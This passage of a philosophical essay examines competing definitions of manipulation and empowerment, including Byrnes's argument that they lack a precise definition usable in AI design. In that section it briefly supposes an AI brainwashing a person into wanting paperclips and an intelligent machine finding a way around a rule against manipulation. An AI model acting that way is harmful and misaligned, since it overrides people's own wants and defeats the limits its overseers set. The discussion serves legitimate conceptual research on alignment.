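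Noggle prefers to use the influencer's ideals, which avoids even this. To apply that version, an observer has to know how much fear Irving thinks is appropriate and how much he is trying to produce. Both are facts about Irving, so people can agree on them whatever they think about fear. This comes closer to a neutral definition than anything that relies on objective ideals. Its drawback is that it doesn't count Janice's sincere father as a manipulator.

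Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, raises a different objection to ideals. If you dress up for a job interview, you make a better impression than the evidence warrants, so the interviewer's state of mind isn't ideal. But nobody would normally call this manipulation. Cohen concludes that the standard has to be what is acceptable by prevailing norms. Under an earlier definition by Sunstein, influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen finds the same standard there, because custom determines how much is sufficient.

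A standard based on custom is neutral in a way, because an anthropologist can describe a society's customs without approving of them. But customs can be bad. If a society expected husbands to make their wives doubt their own judgment, a husband who did so would be following its norms, but he would still be manipulating his wife. Relying on custom alone therefore seems worse than relying on ideals, even if it explains the interview better.

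### Doing without a definition

According to the encyclopedia, Felicia Ackerman's 1995 article includes "unethicalness" in a list of features that bear on whether something is manipulation. The list also includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses.

Suppose an influence is manipulation if it has at least three of those five features. The nurse's flirting is shrewd and plays on a non-rational impulse. If it is ethical, it has only those two features and isn't manipulation. If she used the same line to get the patient to leave her his house, it would also be unethical, so it would be manipulation. A swindler's influence that is deceptive, shrewd and pushy has three features whether or not it is unethical.

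Ackerman wouldn't accept a fixed threshold, because calling the concept vague in its combinations means that there is no such rule. But the simplified version shows that wrongness can help make something manipulation without being necessary or sufficient for it. Irving's manipulation of the terrorist is justified, so not all manipulation is wrong, but wrongness could still decide a borderline case. The same could be true of harm. If so, matched pairs are less decisive than they seem, because the outcome might matter in one pair but not in another.

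Cohen is also skeptical of definitions, partly because he thinks we need a practical grasp of manipulation before we can apply them. In one of his examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet people who could help her career, while privately hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. In another version, David knows that Dina is interested in him, and he approaches her with the same advice and the same hope. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina only in the second version. Gorin's definition covers ulterior motives, but David's motive is the same in both versions, and nothing in the definition indicates that it matters who started the conversation.

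This example is less of a problem for Noggle's account than Cohen suggests. In the second version, David may be letting Dina think that he wants to see her, and Noggle's account could cover that false impression. Cohen has a better counterexample. A beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father would have refused a minute earlier in the street. But he often gives to charity, he already has his hand in his pocket, and he wants his children to learn that other people's needs come first. He acts on his own values and doesn't seem to make any mistake, yet the beggar has manipulated him.

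Cohen compares manipulation to operating a person like a mechanism, and thinks cases of manipulation cluster around clear examples. According to the encyclopedia, the features that make the comparison fit include getting inside the target's head and departing from what one would expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

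None of this makes the concept evaluative. Cohen cites Wood with approval and looks for a purely descriptive account. He thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, and seems so because we think of the most extreme examples. His ordinary examples include setting your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed, and telling your small daughter that dressing faster than you will prove she is a grown-up. He also thinks manipulation makes social life easier, for instance when someone calms another person's insecurities by non-rational means.

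The encyclopedia replies that a neutral concept may suit some scientific purposes, but that people who call an influence manipulation usually mean to criticize it. I think the image of the machine can fit an influence that has nothing wrong with it, so the image isn't itself a criticism, even though people aren't machines. For example, a physiotherapist may move a patient's arm much as one would move a lever, without insulting him.

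Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she writes that most philosophers believe we can say in non-moral terms what makes wrongful manipulation wrong. She disagrees. On her "Reductive View", wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. In a summary on the website Soziopolis, she identifies these as rights against other people's interference, which she distinguishes from a right to act autonomously.

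Wood wanted "manipulation" to refer to facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve. If Gibert is right, the facts that make an influence manipulative don't give us such reasons by themselves. We could then define manipulation as neutrally as we liked, but we couldn't tell whether you had a complaint just from the fact that someone had manipulated you. We would have to ask which of your rights the manipulator had infringed. The right is easy to identify if a salesman has manipulated you out of your savings. It is harder to identify the right Irving infringed when he kept Tonya from going back to her partner, if he wronged her at all. According to the encyclopedia, Gibert needs to find a right for every clearly wrongful case, and we should have independent grounds for believing in that right.

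*Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Gibert's examples of innocent manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and the reply objects that the ethics of manipulative tactics in these areas is very much disputed. This is a fair point about negotiation, but hardly anyone thinks a poker player needs an excuse for bluffing. A defender of the default could say instead that poker players have agreed to a game of bluffing, so the default doesn't apply.

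Barnhill and Sunstein have more practical reasons for not insisting on a definition. In a 2022 paper that the encyclopedia quotes, Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we should identify the specific feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the Facebook experiment, for instance, the company altered people's feelings and didn't tell them. We don't have to agree on whether this was manipulation to ask whether a company may do either of these things.

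Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but he wants the law to recognize a right against some forms of manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. What governments should regulate depends on values. Sunstein also compares defining manipulation to interpretation as understood by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that a good interpretation of a practice has to fit the practice and show it in its best light.

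On this approach, values can affect which definition we choose without affecting how we apply it. Suppose a legislature defines manipulation as hidden influence because it thinks people most need protection from secret influence. An inspector who disagrees could still apply the definition by checking what users were able to notice. Similarly, people may disagree about how much weight each goal should have in a measure of power, but once they have written the weights down, they can calculate the same score. This is enough neutrality for many purposes, but it won't satisfy someone who hoped the definition would be correct regardless of what we want it for.

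### Byrnes's argument from free will

Steven Byrnes has a more radical reason for doubting that either term has a precise definition. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that our ideas of empowerment and manipulation both depend on a false picture of the will:

1. We often treat our own feelings as properties of things, so that excitement seems to be part of what birthdays are. When a person or an animal surprises us, unpredictability likewise seems to belong to its nature, although it really reflects how little we know.
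2. If something moves unpredictably but reliably ends up in the same place, we think of it as wanting to get there. You can't predict exactly how someone will reach for her coffee, but you can predict that she will drink it.
3. We apply these ideas to our own minds and imagine a self whose wants cause things but have no causes. Learning about a cause then seems to take something away from the self. If you find out that a hormone from your empty stomach is making you want food, you may feel a little like its puppet.
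4. Intuitively, people have power if this uncaused self can get what it wants. They have been victims of manipulation if we trace the causes of what they did and arrive at someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we trace the pressing back to Bob.
5. But wants do have causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. The causes of an action therefore never really stop at anybody's will, and the intuitive distinction doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

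Approval then helps determine where we stop tracing. Byrnes thinks we tend to regard motives we are happy with as our own, and motives we are unhappy with as urges that interfere with our free will. If a friend's speeches got you interested in politics, you will probably say she inspired you if you are glad of it, but you may say she manipulated you if you regret it. Byrnes notes that people who are good at changing what others want usually describe their own influence in favorable terms, as in the book title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which uses "influence" rather than "manipulate".

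This is partly a claim about how people use words, and Byrnes supports it with examples, not measurements. One could test it by giving two groups the story of the nurse, with the right pill in one version and the wrong pill in the other, and asking whether she manipulated her patient. If more people said yes when the pill injured him, the outcome would affect what people call manipulation. But that wouldn't prove that harm is part of what the word means. Some readers might just be angry, and others might suspect that the nurse knew about the mix-up. It would help to state in the story that she didn't know, and to ask a third group whether someone can be manipulated without being harmed. If nearly everyone said yes, harm would more likely affect how readily people use the word than what it means.

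Testing for wrongness would be harder, because the obvious way to make the nurse's act worse is to give her a worse motive, and her motive may also affect how she chooses what to say, which matters on a process-based analysis. An experiment on power could avoid this problem by describing the woman's savings identically and varying only how she got the money. If readers said that an inheritance gave her the power to buy a house but that the same sum from a robbery didn't, their moral opinions would be affecting their judgments about power.

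Byrnes acknowledges that something precise might replace both intuitions even if they rest on a mistake. Our intuitive physics is also mistaken in places, yet many of its concepts correspond roughly to concepts in real physics. He therefore considers the proposed replacements, including the indifference test and comparisons with what a person would otherwise have wanted, and rejects each as a solution to his problem.

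One proposal uses Abram Demski's notion of "Vingean agency", which counts something as an agent if you can predict the results it will achieve better than the actions it will take. Byrnes objects that if an AI brainwashed you into wanting paperclips, and you then made clever plans to get them, you would still be an agent in this sense. Another proposal is to have AI systems avoid large effects because changing a person's goals has unusually large ones, though good advice also changes people's goals.

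Byrnes concludes, as a "current guess", that manipulation, empowerment and several related concepts have no "True Name", or none that would help in designing AI. A True Name is a definition that an AI couldn't satisfy while defeating its purpose. That is a demanding standard, since a hospital could have a usable rule against manipulating patients even if a very intelligent machine could find a way around it.

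### Replies to Byrnes

The argument is much weaker for empowerment than for manipulation. Byrnes claims that the better you can model people, the less sense it makes to say that they have power, because you can see that their decisions have causes. But we can count the legal moves open to a chess program even though its code determines which one it will play. Similarly, someone who knew everything about Nora's brain could predict that she would go to the garden, but it would still be true that she would reach the library if she tried. A capacity-based analysis depends on what would happen if people chose differently, which doesn't require their choices to be uncaused.

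One commenter on Byrnes's post makes a similar point about wanting. In control theory, a system controls for something if it works to reduce the gap between how things are and some target, as a thermostat does with temperature. Nothing in this process is uncaused. Byrnes answers that a muddled everyday concept can exist alongside a well-defined one that resembles it, and that arguing about whether the first was "really" the second is pointless. Even if that is true, anyone who wants a working definition of power can use the well-defined concept.

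Another commenter describes deception without mentioning free will. Two parties each have preferences, and the first tells the second falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the second false beliefs. The second then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first's preferences. This description covers the case of Bob and the button, and it doesn't mention welfare, approval or uncaused choices. The commenter concludes that such concepts don't have to depend on the false picture. Byrnes replies that he raised the intuitions about free will mainly to make readers take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no precise definition. He says we can be confident that socks exist without being able to define them mathematically, but he doesn't think we can be as confident about manipulation.

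The commenter's description shows that at least one form of influence has a definition of the kind Byrnes doubts. But it is too narrow as a definition of manipulation, because Mark can manipulate his wife by threatening to hurt himself unless she eats lunch, without giving her any false beliefs. It may also be too broad. In an example from Cohen, a grumpy man who doesn't want to talk tells a passerby that he doesn't know the way to the market, though he does. The passerby believes him and walks on, as the man wanted. Cohen thinks the man lies but doesn't manipulate, since he wants nothing to do with the passerby and takes no interest in how the passerby's mind works.

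John Wentworth, who also writes about the theory of AI, argues that a precise definition probably exists even though nobody has found it. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Wentworth suggests that a general intelligence solves hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones and giving these to other instances of the same problem-solving module, each with its own subgoal. One instance might achieve its subgoal more efficiently by overwriting another's, so that both worked on the same thing. If this happened constantly, the mind could never solve a complicated problem. Any powerful general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would converge on a natural way to do this.

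Byrnes doubts that human minds have separate modules in this sense. Suppose you want to look nice tonight, your wool sweater is wet, and you are leaving in ten minutes. Only the dryer's highest heat would dry it in time, but that would shrink it. You don't stop caring how you look just to get the sweater dry, and Byrnes thinks this is because the goal of looking nice stays at the back of your mind while you think about the dryer. Wentworth answers that the real danger is a subgoal that takes over more and more of your attention, and that people often lose sight of why they started something. Byrnes agrees that this happens, but says people later notice they have missed their actual goal and learn from it.

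Another commenter thinks Wentworth's point holds even without separate modules. If you need to buy food, you might set a reminder for your future self, but you wouldn't make yourself vomit so that you'd be hungrier later and buy more. So people somehow distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of influencing themselves, usually without thinking about it.

Given these examples, a mind plausibly needs some such constraint, but the constraint may not apply between people. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, so we can call one part's interference with another improper if it makes the whole mind worse at achieving that goal. The caretaker and Nora have no such common goal. If we used her good as the standard instead, we would have a welfare-based analysis again, and if we used what she wants, we would have to decide whether to count the wants that the caretaker gave her.
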